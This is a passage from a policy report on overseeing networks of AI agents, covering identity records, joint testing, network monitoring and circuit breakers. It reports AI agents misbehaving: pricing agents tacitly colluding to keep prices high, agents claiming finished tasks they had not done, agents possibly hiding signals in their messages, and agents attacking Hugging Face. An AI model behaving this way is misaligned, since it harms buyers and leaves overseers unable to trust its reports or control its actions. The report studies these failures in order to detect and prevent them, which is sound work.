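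A reader of the site could not have known this. A thousand agents endorsing the same idea might have had a thousand owners or one. The first case might be emergent behaviour and the second designed coordination, and the two would need completely different remedies. Wiz also found that the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was a program or a person posting as one.

An agent needs an identifier that can be traced to an accountable person or firm. The public does not need to see the name, as with a car's number plate, as long as someone with the right authority can look it up. The identifier should also be hard to copy, so engineers favour cryptographic keys, which are secret codes that let an agent prove its identity without revealing the code.

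Delegation makes it harder to record how components interacted. Suppose a pump maker tells its purchasing agent to buy 500 bearings for no more than $5,000. The agent hires another company's shipping agent, which calls on a third company's customs agent. Srinivasan points out that no human chose this combination, and that a deployer may not know which agents did its work. A list of approved suppliers would not show which agents took part, so each agent has to record the delegation when it happens, including who granted the authority, what it covers and when it expires.

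Some of the tools for keeping such records already exist. OAuth is a widely used standard that lets one program act in another on a user's behalf without the user's password. An extension published in 2020 lets the digital permit for this access identify both the user and the program acting for them. The permit can also record the chain of programs that acted earlier. Under the standard, however, those earlier entries are for information only, and a receiving system must not rely on them when deciding whether to grant access.

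The instructions also need fixed fields for the task, the spending limit and the deadline. If the purchasing agent writes only "keep shipping costs reasonable", the next agent does not receive the $5,000 limit. With fixed fields, the next agent's software can reject an order that exceeds the limit, and an investigator can see where a limit was changed or lost.

Even a full transcript may be hard to interpret. Reid and colleagues note that agents could hide signals in ordinary-looking messages, or that their exchanges could drift into language people can't follow. Records can also be wrong, as investigators found after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Keeping the operator's own copy of each message is safer than relying on what the agents log about themselves. Software can search such logs for the cause of a failure, but it can't recover information that was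 never recorded.

### Standards, and who could issue identities

NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, with agent identity as a research priority. A related concept paper considers how existing identity standards, such as OAuth, could be adapted for agents, but it is an early consultation and is not binding. Srinivasan describes more progress on logging. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, has published common formats for recording an agent's actions and tool use, and a group at the World Wide Web Consortium is working on identity. She argues that the main thing missing is a law requiring anyone to use them, but this is only partly right, because a law could hardly require a common identity standard before one exists. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues still listed agent identity standards as a gap.

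A marketplace can issue identifiers and refuse agents that lack one. Nobody has that power in an open environment, and each possible issuer covers only some agents. Companies that host agents can identify their customers, but anyone can run free software such as OpenClaw on their own computer. Payment networks can identify who pays, which helps only when an agent buys something. Governments could tie agents to national identity schemes, but this would considerably reduce privacy and have little reach abroad.

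Finance offers a more promising model. After the 2008 crisis, regulators found they could not easily tell which companies had lent to which, and the G20 governments backed a worldwide register of legal entities. Approved organisations in many countries issue each entity a 20-character code under common rules. Since 2018, EU investment firms have generally had to refuse to trade for clients that are eligible for a code but do not have one. A similar register could identify firms that deploy agents, though it would not cover most individuals.

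Websites already rely on private companies to issue certificates that browsers trust. Most of these certificates prove only that someone controls a web address. One bad issuer can do a lot of damage. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer, created false certificates for Google and other sites, and browser makers stopped trusting the company. Any scheme for certifying agents would need a way to expel an issuer that does its job badly.

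The scheme can be useful even if some agents have no identifier. A website could let those agents read its pages but not place orders, which would give honest deployers a reason to register.

### Objections to keeping the records

Cost is a fair objection, given the CAT's history, and agents' conversations take up more space than share orders. One answer is to keep the full text for a short time and the identifiers, times and links for much longer, and preserve everything as soon as someone reports a problem. This works better for sudden failures than for slow ones. If prices in the machine-parts marketplace crept up over two years, the text of the early negotiations that explained the rise might be gone.

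A database of everyone's dealings also creates risks, because its contents can be exposed or altered. Wiz found email addresses and private messages in Moltbook's open database, and outsiders could alter posts, which made it unreliable as a record. Keeping names out of the central record, as the CAT now does, reduces the harm from a leak. But regulators must then get the names through older channels, and one industry group told the SEC that a single response could contain tens or hundreds of thousands of unencrypted social security numbers. Brokers also have ten business days to reply, which is tolerable for an inquiry but too slow to stop a failure in progress.

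Firms also worry that a record of their agents' inputs and instructions would reveal how they set prices. A firm could keep the record itself and give the operator only a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An investigator who later obtained the file could use the code to check whether it was the original. The fingerprint would not prove that the original was accurate, and the rules would need a penalty for firms that lose their files.

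Letting rivals see one another's data could cause the harm that the records are meant to explain, since sellers who can watch each other's deals find it easier to keep prices high. The records should therefore go to the operator or a regulator, and participants should get only delayed totals. The CAT's rules forbid commercial use of its pooled data for similar reasons. They also keep the data from private litigants, so an investor who lost money in a crash could not use it to sue. Designers of records for AI agents will have to decide whether the people harmed may see them, preferably before firms agree to supply the data.

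## Testing components together before they are connected

Good records help explain a failure after it happens, but engineers can sometimes find it beforehand with a joint test, in which they run the components together in a closed copy of the network. Testing each component alone cannot reliably reveal such failures, even when the individual tests are good.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) first tested several language models individually by having each set prices for a firm with no competitors. GPT-4 did best. They then made two GPT-4 agents compete, and both soon charged well above the competitive price. The individual test had measured whether a model could find a profitable price, and a model that can do this may also find that undercutting a rival reduces profits. Questioning the model would not have revealed the problem either.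 When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, it answered that it would not.

### Simulated pricing experiments

The competing agents worked in a simulated market used earlier in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. If each firm sets its most profitable price for a single round, given the other's price, each charges about 1.47 and earns about 22. If one owner controlled both firms, it would charge 1.92 and earn about 34 from each.

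High prices are hard to sustain because each firm can earn more by undercutting the other. Under the experiment's demand formula, a firm that lowers its price from 1.92 to 1.66 earns about 41 that round, while a rival that stays at 1.92 earns about 20. The cut is worthwhile unless the rival responds with low prices of its own.

Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning programs, which start with no knowledge of the market, try out prices and record how profitable each one was. The programs could see each other's past prices but had no other contact. They typically ended up with 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a single owner could have made. To find out how, the economists forced one program to cut its price for one round. The other program responded with its own price cut, a punishment that nobody had written into either program, and both then returned to high prices over several rounds.

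Critics doubted that this would happen in a real market, because the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. Language models are already trained, so Fish and colleagues needed only 300 rounds per run. Each agent received the last 100 rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or reveal that the rival was a program.

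The researchers tested two prompts, the written instructions given to a model, in 21 runs each. In the "cautious" prompt, they told agents not to do anything that undermined profitability. In the "exploratory" prompt, they encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that lower prices usually lead to more sales. Prices ended above the competitive level under both prompts, but they were much higher under the cautious one, sometimes above 1.92.

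The agents' attempts to avoid price wars may be one reason for this result. Of the 239 sentences in their notes that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Fish and colleagues then rewound the simulations to early rounds and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent's next price rose by 0.039 on average. This increase is small, so avoiding price wars probably explains only part of the result.

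Two experiments in 2026 tested newer models. Fish and colleagues repeated the cautious-prompt runs with GPT-5.2 in February. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tried both prompts on DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model. Garra's collusion index puts the results on one scale, where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the single owner's price:

index = (average price − 1.47) ÷ (1.92 − 1.47)

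| Model and prompt | Runs | Average price | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, exploratory | 21 | 1.69 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.2, cautious | 21 | 1.79 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, cautious | 7 | 1.73 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, exploratory | 7 | 1.40 | −0.17 |

The effect therefore still appears after two years of progress in language models, but its size depends heavily on the model and the prompt. With the exploratory prompt, DeepSeek agents priced slightly below the competitive level on average.

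Garra also used the simulation to compare remedies. When the cautious prompt also warned that someone was monitoring the market, the index fell from 0.57 to 0.24. A hidden penalty, which grew the longer an agent overcharged, lowered it to 0.08. Adding a third seller with random prices pushed the two agents' prices below the competitive level for that larger market. The penalty looks like the most practical of the three, but Garra calculated it from the competitive price, which a regulator of a real market would have to estimate.

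### Conventions, loops and breakdowns

Groups of agents can also develop a shared habit when profit is not involved. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) paired up 24 copies of a language model at random and had each choose a letter from a list of ten. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they differed. Each agent remembered its last five encounters and was not told that it belonged to a group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group settled on one letter within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

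Another result matters more to people who certify components. Choosing only between Q and M, Llama-3.1 agents with no history picked M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. By their third encounter, agents picked M 56.3% of the time, and the group as a whole favoured M.

The bias came from how agents reacted to mixed histories. An agent that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, chose M next 85% of the time. After the mirror-image history, an agent chose Q only 45% of the time. A tester could in principle have found this by giving one agent every possible history. Two letters and five remembered encounters give 1,024 full histories (4⁵), but ten letters give 10 billion (100⁵). Running the group shows which of those histories occur.

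The researchers also added agents that always used the rival letter, to see how many it would take to convert the rest. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. It would therefore be risky to assume that a few such agents can't convert one network because they failed to convert another.

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) objected that the models may have recognised a textbook exercise. When they showed the instructions to 14 models, most identified a coordination game and many predicted that the players would converge. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered that the models they questioned all assumed a game between two players, so they were not recalling results about populations. Recall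 also would not explain why some Llama-3.1 groups abandoned a letter they had already agreed on. The reply is convincing about the bias but less so about convergence, since repeating a successful choice is an obvious move. The practical lesson for testers is to use real tasks, because a model may behave differently when the situation doesn't resemble a known puzzle.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested agents under more realistic conditions. They gave six agents email accounts, a chat service and control of their own virtual machines, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. In one test, a researcher asked two agents to respond to each other's messages and add a follow-up question each time. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments used to measure model use. One agent also set up a background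 job to check for new messages indefinitely. Answering every message with a question does little harm when the other party is a person, because a person will eventually lose interest and stop replying.

The same study shows how easily testers can misread what they see. In an earlier incident, an owner shut down an agent that seemed to be stuck in a loop, but a person had in fact been prompting the agents every few messages. In other cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when they hadn't. Testers therefore need to check the machines and accounts directly. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist and did not estimate how common they are. People also started most of the agents' actions, so the study offers limited evidence about agents left to themselves.

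In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) examined records from seven software frameworks in which agents cooperate on tasks such as programming, and identified 14 kinds of failure. Roughly a third of the failures they counted arose between agents, for example when one withheld information or ignored another's input. The rest came from poor design or inadequate checking of results. The agents failed even though they were working towards the same goal, so a company that owns every component still needs to test them together.

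### How to run a joint test

The experiments suggest a procedure, which the operator of the machine-parts marketplace could follow before letting forty firms' agents trade.

1. Assemble the real configuration. Use the same model versions, prompts, tools, spending limits and marketplace rules as the live system will have. Decide in advance what counts as a failure, such as prices more than 10% above a chosen benchmark.
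2. Start with two agents, then add a few more. With a small group, an engineer can still read the messages and trace a bad result to its cause.
3. Run many rounds. A one-day test of the two booksellers' programs would have shown a price rise of about 27%, which might have passed for an ordinary adjustment.
4. Inject faults, which means causing problems on purpose. Delay the price feed, silence an agent, send an order twice or misplace a decimal point in an offer. Replace one agent with another that always undercuts.
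5. Widen the test. Add the remaining agents, then allow real deals with low spending limits while someone stands ready to disconnect them.

Fault injection is especially informative because many dangerous responses stay hidden during normal operation. Calvano and colleagues discovered the punishment strategy only by forcing a price cut. A tester can also rewind a simulation, which is impossible with human traders, and run the same moment with and without the fault, as Fish and colleagues did when they replaced an agent's notes.

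### Who can host the test

Under singular governance, the company that owns all the agents can build and test a copy of the system. The main obstacle is inside the company, where one team may own the password agent and another the file-access agent, so someone needs the authority to make both teams take part.

Under federated governance, the components may belong to rival firms, none of which can run the test alone. A pump maker's prompt might reveal the most the firm is willing to pay for bearings, so the firm will not hand its agent to a supplier. The firms need a host they all trust to keep the agents confidential. The host would run the agents together, give each firm its own results and tell all of them whether the group had passed.

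The marketplace operator is well suited to host the tests because it already has the trading software and can refuse to connect an agent that has not taken part. But it earns more when prices rise, so a regulator or independent laboratory should help set the pass mark and see the full results. A firm might submit a milder agent than the one it intends to use. The host could keep a cryptographic fingerprint of the submitted files and compare it with the live version, but this would not reveal a change to a model that runs on its maker's computers.

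Stock markets already do some of this testing. Since 2018, EU rules have required trading venues to offer their members a test environment, and members must certify that they have tested their programs for the risk of disorderly trading. A firm can meet this requirement by running its own program against a simulated market, without its rivals' programs. In the US, the SEC requires exchanges to test their backup systems with selected members at least once a year and to coordinate these tests across the industry. These tests include competing firms, but they check whether systems connect, not how trading programs react to one another. A marketplace for AI agents would need to combine the two approaches by testing how competing firms' agents behave together.

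No host can gather all the components in an open environment, because nobody knows what they all are. A deployer can still test its agent against widely used agents and others built to cause trouble. A model maker or public laboratory could keep a permanent site for these tests. They can expose weaknesses in the deployer's agent but can't show how the whole population of agents will behave.

### How much a clean result proves

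Fifty components form 1,225 pairs (50 × 49 ÷ 2) and 19,600 groups of three. Testing every pair would miss any failure that needs three components, and few hosts will test every group of three. They will have to choose combinations that seem likely or dangerous, and they may choose badly.

Even a single combination needs many runs. Suppose a host completes 300 independent runs without a failure. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the host can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. In a live network with 10,000 comparable interactions a day, a 1% rate would mean 100 failures a day. As a rule of thumb, the highest failure rate that remains plausible is three divided by the number of clean runs. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the host would therefore need about 30,000 clean runs.

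For very small tests, the exact calculation is better. When Garra added a third seller, none of the seven runs with the cautious prompt ended above the competitive price. At 95% confidence, that result is still compatible with a failure rate as high as 35%.

Cost may not be the main obstacle. Garra spent roughly $100 on 84 main runs, or about $1.20 each. At that price, 30,000 runs would cost about $36,000, and 300 runs for each of the 1,225 pairs would cost about $440,000. More capable models and longer tasks would cost more.

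Independence is harder to achieve. If all 300 runs begin with the same prices and the same level of demand, they may all miss a failure that occurs only when supplies are short. The host should vary the starting conditions, and the 1% figure applies only to the range of conditions it tested. A failure during a test is much stronger evidence than a clean result, because one failure proves that the configuration can fail.

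### From the laboratory to a live network

The pricing simulations are much simpler than real markets, mostly involving two sellers, steady demand and prices that everyone can see. Adding sellers seems to weaken the effect. In Calvano and colleagues' experiments, the programs' share of the extra profit fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. The effect might therefore be weaker among forty competing firms than between two.

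Other simplifications could make the simulations understate the risk. Agents in the machine-parts marketplace exchange messages, whereas the simulated sellers could react only to prices. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, in which agents that could communicate used that ability to collude. Data from German petrol stations also suggest that pricing software can raise prices in real markets. The evidence is good enough to justify testing pricing agents together, but the percentages from a two-seller simulation are not a forecast for a particular marketplace.

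Sensitivity to prompts also makes forecasting harder. In theory, sellers who care less about future profits should be quicker to undercut, because a later price war worries them less. Fish and colleagues added an instruction to value early profits more highly, and the average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685, while the agents mentioned price wars more often in their notes. Reading a prompt is therefore a poor way to predict its effect. The test should run each deployer's actual prompt and a few small variations of it, because deployers will keep editing their prompts.

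Finally, the network changes after the test. Adding a component to a network of 50 creates 50 new pairs, and an update to a widely used model can change dozens of components at once. Changing one component's prompt can also affect how another behaves. Fish and colleagues found that an agent with the cautious prompt charged less when its rival had the exploratory prompt than when both had the cautious one. A test result should therefore list the versions and prompts it covers, and expire when enough of them change. The host has to decide how much change is enough, and research offers little guidance. Reid and colleagues list the evaluation of multi-agent systems among the methods that are still missing. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Networks of Agents and Emergent Properties*, a call for research proposals, warns that results that apply to large networks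 of advanced agents will be difficult to produce.

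## Detecting emergent behaviour in a running network

A live network soon grows beyond what any joint test of its components covered, so someone has to monitor it while it runs. Monitoring each component separately and raising an alarm when one departs from its usual behaviour can miss a dangerous change, even when every alarm works.

Take 1,000 trading programs that each buy and sell, with orders that typically vary by 1 unit a minute (their standard deviation). If the programs act independently, most of the buying cancels the selling, and the total varies by about 32 units, the square root of 1,000. Now give every pair of programs a correlation of 0.05, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means moving in lockstep. The total then varies by about 226 units:

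√(1,000 + 1,000 × 999 × 0.05) ≈ 226

Each program's orders still vary by 1 unit, so someone watching a single program would notice nothing. Only 5% of the variance in each program's orders is shared, perhaps because all the programs react to the same price, but the shared part doesn't cancel when the orders are added up.

Watching a single pair of programs would not help much either, because an analyst would need about 1,500 minutes of data, more than a day, to distinguish a correlation of 0.05 from chance. The change shows up in the total within minutes. If the programs are independent, the total should swing by more than 100 units about once every ten hours, but with the correlation it does so in about two minutes out of three.

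### What each method needs and misses

A limit on the total is the simplest network-level check, but it needs data from every component and a good estimate of what is normal. It misses patterns that leave the total unchanged, such as one group of programs steadily losing money to another. Normal behaviour also changes as the network grows. If 1,000 independent programs become 2,000, the usual variation in the total rises from 32 to 45 even when nothing is wrong. The monitor can recalculate the limit every month, but then a slow price rise becomes part of the baseline. The operator of the machine-parts marketplace should therefore also compare prices with a fixed reference from before the agents arrived.

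Measuring the correlation between components can show that they are becoming more alike before the total reaches its limit. The analyst needs a record of each component's actions, timed on comparable clocks. Delayed reactions are easy to miss. The two booksellers' programs changed their prices hours apart, so an analyst who compared the changes minute by minute would have found no relationship. Programs may also be correlated because they all sell on the same bad news, without ever reacting to one another, so the analyst has to remove the effect of such shared inputs before attributing the correlation to interaction.

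An influence map shows which component affects which. In a test proposed by the economist Clive Granger in 1969, the analyst draws an arrow from A to B if A's past actions improve a prediction of B's next action based on B's own past. With enough price history, the test would have produced arrows in both directions between the booksellers' programs, which is the loop that Eisen worked out by hand. But 1,000 programs have 999,000 possible arrows, so a test that is wrong 0.1% of the time would produce about 1,000 false ones. It can also produce a false arrow between two programs that both follow an unseen third at different speeds.

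A map of agents' interactions drawn only from messages will be incomplete. Reid and colleagues recount a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025 an agent running OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a matching name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. The false belief spread through the file system without any message. A monitor that recorded which agent created each file, and from what source, might have shown that this file had no source.

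### Measuring coordination directly

Comparing programs two at a time can miss some coordination. Suppose programs A and B each buy or sell at random, and C buys when A and B do different things and sells otherwise. The actions of any two programs look unrelated, but together they determine what the third does. Information theorists call information that only a combination provides "synergy".

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for synergy in groups of ten AI agents playing a guessing game. Each agent picks a number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. They can't see one another's guesses and don't know how many agents are playing. If they all respond the same way, the group overshoots, then undershoots, so it helps if they settle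 into different roles.

Riedl's main test for pairs of agents works like this:

1. Record how far each guess is above or below an equal share of the target, and sort the results into two categories, high and low.
2. Take two agents and count how often each combination in one round, such as high and low, leads to each combination in the next.
3. Calculate how much the pair's current combination helps to predict its next one. Separate what one agent alone reveals, what either agent would reveal, and what only the two together reveal. The last part is the synergy.
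4. Repeat this for all 45 pairs and take the median.
5. Shuffle the records to break up any coordination, recalculate the score, and do this 200 times. The group's real score counts as significant if fewer than 5% of the shuffled scores match it.

The shuffling matters because short records produce some apparent synergy by chance. Riedl also ran a whole-group test, which checks whether the group's total error provides more information about its next error than the sum of what each agent's guess provides separately. This test can miss real synergy when the agents' guesses contain overlapping information, because the sum counts that information more than once.

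Across 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents, the pair test detected significant synergy in about 32%. The whole-group test detected it in only about 3.5%, less than the 5% expected by chance if no group were coordinated. Riedl obtained a highly significant result by combining all 600 groups, which supports the claim that such agents can coordinate. The combined result is little help to a marketplace operator, who needs to know whether the agents in a single network are coordinating.

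The scores also depend on the analyst's choices. With three categories instead of two, the pair test's share fell from 32% to 20%. The share was 18% when Riedl gave the agents personas and told them to consider what others might do, compared with 37% under plain instructions. But the groups with personas were the most stably coordinated by another measure, which tests how well three agents' guesses together predict the group's error. An operator who relied on the pair test alone could therefore see the score fall as coordination improved.

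A high score is not evidence of harm, since groups in Riedl's experiment did better at the game when their agents both complemented one another and aligned on the goal. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) uses this experiment to show how researchers can test whether a group is more than the sum of its parts. That is a sensible standard for research, but Riedl used only one game, and the pair test has the same limitation as joint tests of pairs. Checking every group of three in a network of 1,000 programs would take about 166 million calculations. For now, such measures are better used as a reason to investigate further than as an alarm.

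### Detecting a change at German petrol stations

In an outcome screen, the analyst first looks for signs of harm, such as rising profit margins, repeated near misses or shortages, and compares them with what would probably have happened otherwise. The search for a mechanism comes later. Canada's Competition Bureau, in *Algorithmic pricing and competition* (2025), says pricing programs are more likely to help firms coordinate where there are few sellers, similar products, visible prices and frequent interactions. Petrol stations fit this description well, so they are a good place to look.

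Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report price changes in real time to the Federal Cartel Office, the country's competition authority. Learning-based pricing software became widely available to them around 2017, but there was no public record of which stations used it. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used the price data to infer which ones did.

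Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote the study, explain its method in an article of the same name. The economists chose four markers: how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each marker, they found the week in which a station's behaviour changed most sharply. A single change could have many causes, so they counted a station as an adopter only if at least two markers changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

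Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, since a good manager might both buy the software and raise profits in other ways. The economists therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, reasoning that support from headquarters would not depend on one station's manager. They estimated that adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. The increase appeared only at stations with local competitors.

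In local markets with two or three stations, margins did not rise when only some stations adopted the software. When all of them did, margins were almost 40% higher than in markets where none had. If the software had only been better at predicting demand, a lone adopter should have gained too. This is the pattern one would expect from emergent behaviour, and testing one station's software against rivals without it would not have revealed it.

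Where all the stations had adopted pricing software, each became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This resembles the punishment that pricing programs learned in simulations. In an earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found that margins began to rise only about a year after every local station had adopted the software. An authority that checked after six months might have found no increase and ended its inquiry.

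Even so, the study can't show which stations used the software. The 2021 draft used three markers and classified about 30% of stations as adopters, compared with 20% in the later version. The main pattern held in both versions, but the estimated size of the effect depends partly on the method of identifying adopters.

The study also does not show whether local rivals bought the same program. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) noted this gap and rated the evidence in an early draft of the study "weak positive". A supplier that served every station in a town might have pooled their data, which would be closer to designed coordination. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of pricing software to find out.

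It is also unclear how the programs raised margins. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) points out that prices in the German data changed about once an hour, whereas Calvano and colleagues' simulated programs needed about a million steps to settle, which would take 114 years at one step an hour. Real programs may learn faster, and suppliers say theirs train on historical data first. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) shows in a theoretical model that fast automated pricing can lead to collusive price levels without the usual collusive strategies. Assad and colleagues say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any fuel brand or software firm. Their results would justify an inquiry but don't establish that anyone broke the law.

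### Why most alarms will be false

Someone monitoring a fast network may have only minutes to examine its data, whereas the economists had years. Because serious events are rare, false alarms are a problem even for a good check.

Consider a check that runs every minute and gives a false alarm 0.1% of the time. In 200 days it runs 288,000 times and gives about 288 false alarms. If one real event occurs in that period and the check has a 90% chance of catching it, about 1 alarm in 320 is real. The operator can set a stricter threshold, but it will then miss more events. The table shows the trade-off, with illustrative chances of catching the event:

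| False-alarm rate per check | False alarms in 200 days | Chance of catching the event | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 288 | 90% | 1 in 320 |
| 0.01% | 29 | 80% | 1 in 37 |
| 0.001% | 3 | 60% | 1 in 6 |

Requiring alarms in two consecutive minutes would cut 288 false alarms to fewer than one only if the minutes were independent. They rarely are, because a burst of unusual but harmless trading can last several minutes. A different kind of evidence is more useful than a second alarm. For example, an analyst might use the total as a quick first screen, then check whether correlations have risen and read the logs of the components that moved most.

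At the 0.1% rate, the operator gets about ten false alarms a week. If each takes an hour to investigate, that is little more than one working day, which most operators could spare. Keeping analysts alert after a hundred false alarms in a row is harder. Running the same check separately on each of 1,000 programs would be unworkable because it would produce about one false alarm every minute.

Staffing should match how quickly the harm develops. Fast harms need continuous cover, which takes at least five full-time people because a week has 168 hours and staff need holidays. These staff also need immediate access to the logs and a contact at every deployer. Detecting a slow harm, such as petrol margins that rise over a year, requires an economist with time to study old data rather than a night shift. An operator that spends its whole budget on a control room may never hire one.

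The person on duty also needs to know what they may do without asking. If every alarm at the 0.1% rate halted the network, it would stop needlessly more than once a day. An analyst should be free to take steps that cause little disruption at once, such as preserving records, calling deployers and checking more often. A more disruptive step, such as halting the network, should require stronger evidence or a much stricter threshold. In the machine-parts marketplace, someone who does not earn a bonus on sales should decide whether to take such a step. The records open to the regulator should include the alarms that staff dismissed.

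### Who answers for a missed warning

When emergent behaviour goes undetected, the first party to consider responsible is whoever held the data, especially if they also ran the components. OpenAI found only on 20 July 2026 that its agents had probably carried out an attack on Hugging Face that had ended a week earlier. But holding data does not by itself create a duty to analyse it. Germany introduced petrol-price reporting partly because of concerns about tacit collusion, so its Cartel Office had both the prices and a reason to study them. In 2018 the Monopoly Commission, which advises the German government, called for more monitoring and evidence on pricing algorithms. The first estimates came from outside the office, in a 2020 draft by Assad and colleagues. It would be harsh to call this a failure by the office, which had no list of software users and still has no proof of an offence.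 Once outsiders have published such a result, though, the holder of the data has less excuse for not checking it.

A check that catches 90% of events will miss one in ten even if everybody does their job, so a missed event alone does not justify blaming whoever set the threshold. It is fairer to judge them on whether they estimated the misses and false alarms in advance, wrote down their reasons, and had someone with authority accept the risk. An analyst who dismissed the real alarm after 300 false ones has a better defence than a manager who knew about the false alarms and left the threshold alone. The manager's defence is weaker still if they had made the check less sensitive to avoid interrupting sales.

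Parties that never asked about the network's behaviour are the hardest to hold to account, because their failure to ask leaves no record. They might include a regulator with the power to demand data, or a deployer that saw its profits rise and didn't ask why. A reporting timetable would help. The marketplace operator could send the regulator monthly figures on prices, totals and correlations, and the regulator would have to reply in writing. Any missing report or reply would then be visible, and someone would have to explain it.

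People outside the network may notice a problem first. A factory buyer, for example, may see forty suppliers raise their prices together. Such a warning is useful only if somebody has a duty to receive it and reply. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the European Commission's draft guidelines on reporting serious AI incidents for assuming that one system is at fault, and for giving users, researchers and whistleblowers no structured way to report. The postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties leaves time to add one.

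## Stopping the network, and who may do it

An alarm is useful only if someone can act on it, and in a fast network the first action may have to be automatic. A circuit breaker is a rule that halts activity across a network when a measured quantity passes a set limit. US stock markets adopted one in 1988, after the 1987 crash. The flash crash of 6 May 2010 is the clearest example of what such a rule can do. Futures trading paused for five seconds, while most share trading continued.

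### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Share prices were already falling that day, partly because of fears about Greek government debt. At 2:32 pm in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The E-Mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The program's target was to keep its sales at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the timed account published by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures.

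This rule created feedback, because the program sold more whenever other traders dealt more, even if they were only passing the same contracts around. According to the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), high-frequency traders dealt in more than 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds before the low, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. Under the rule, that volume called for the fund's program to sell about 2,400 more contracts.

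The traders who normally absorb such imbalances were too small to absorb this one. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors reducing their holdings sold over 80,000 contracts, and investors increasing theirs bought about 50,000, according to figures reprinted by Mother Jones (2010). That left about 30,000 for others to take. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the 16 busiest high-frequency accounts rarely held more than 4,000 contracts between them, and slower market makers held about half as many. The E-Mini fell 5.1% in those 13 minutes. By the end, buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their morning level.

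Duffy (2010), then executive chairman of the futures exchange CME, told a Senate committee that at 2:45:28 the E-Mini dropped 12.75 points in about half a second on sales of 1,100 contracts. The drop set off the exchange's automatic pause. For five seconds, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). Buyers returned, the price steadied, and over the next 23 minutes it rose 6.4%.

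Many individual shares and exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which trade like shares, kept falling. Some sellers could trade only at "stub quotes", placeholder prices that dealers posted because they had to quote something. About 2 billion shares worth $56 billion were traded between 2:40 and 3:00, some at a penny and others at $100,000, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. The exchanges cancelled these trades, but they chose the 60% cut-off afterwards, so an investor who had sold at half price bore the loss. In a preliminary count, the SEC and CFTC (2010) found cancelled trades in 326 securities, almost 70% of them ETFs.

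CME Group argued that the pause had stabilised its market, and noted that share trading had no such mechanism. CME had an interest in saying so, but the regulators agreed that a pause can give people time to reconsider and programs time to reset (reprinted by the blog Misunderstood Finance, 2010). A single episode can't show what would have happened without the pause. The largest ETF tracking the S&P 500 also recovered soon after the E-Mini, without a pause of its own, probably because traders keep the two prices close together. Individual shares were less closely linked to the futures.

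### Who or what caused it

The regulators blamed the fund's large sale in an already unsettled market and the withdrawal of buyers that followed. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders made the fall worse but did not start it. During the fall, they adjusted their holdings in response to price changes in almost the same way as on the three previous days. Their programs therefore caused much more trouble on 6 May than on a calm day without behaving very differently.

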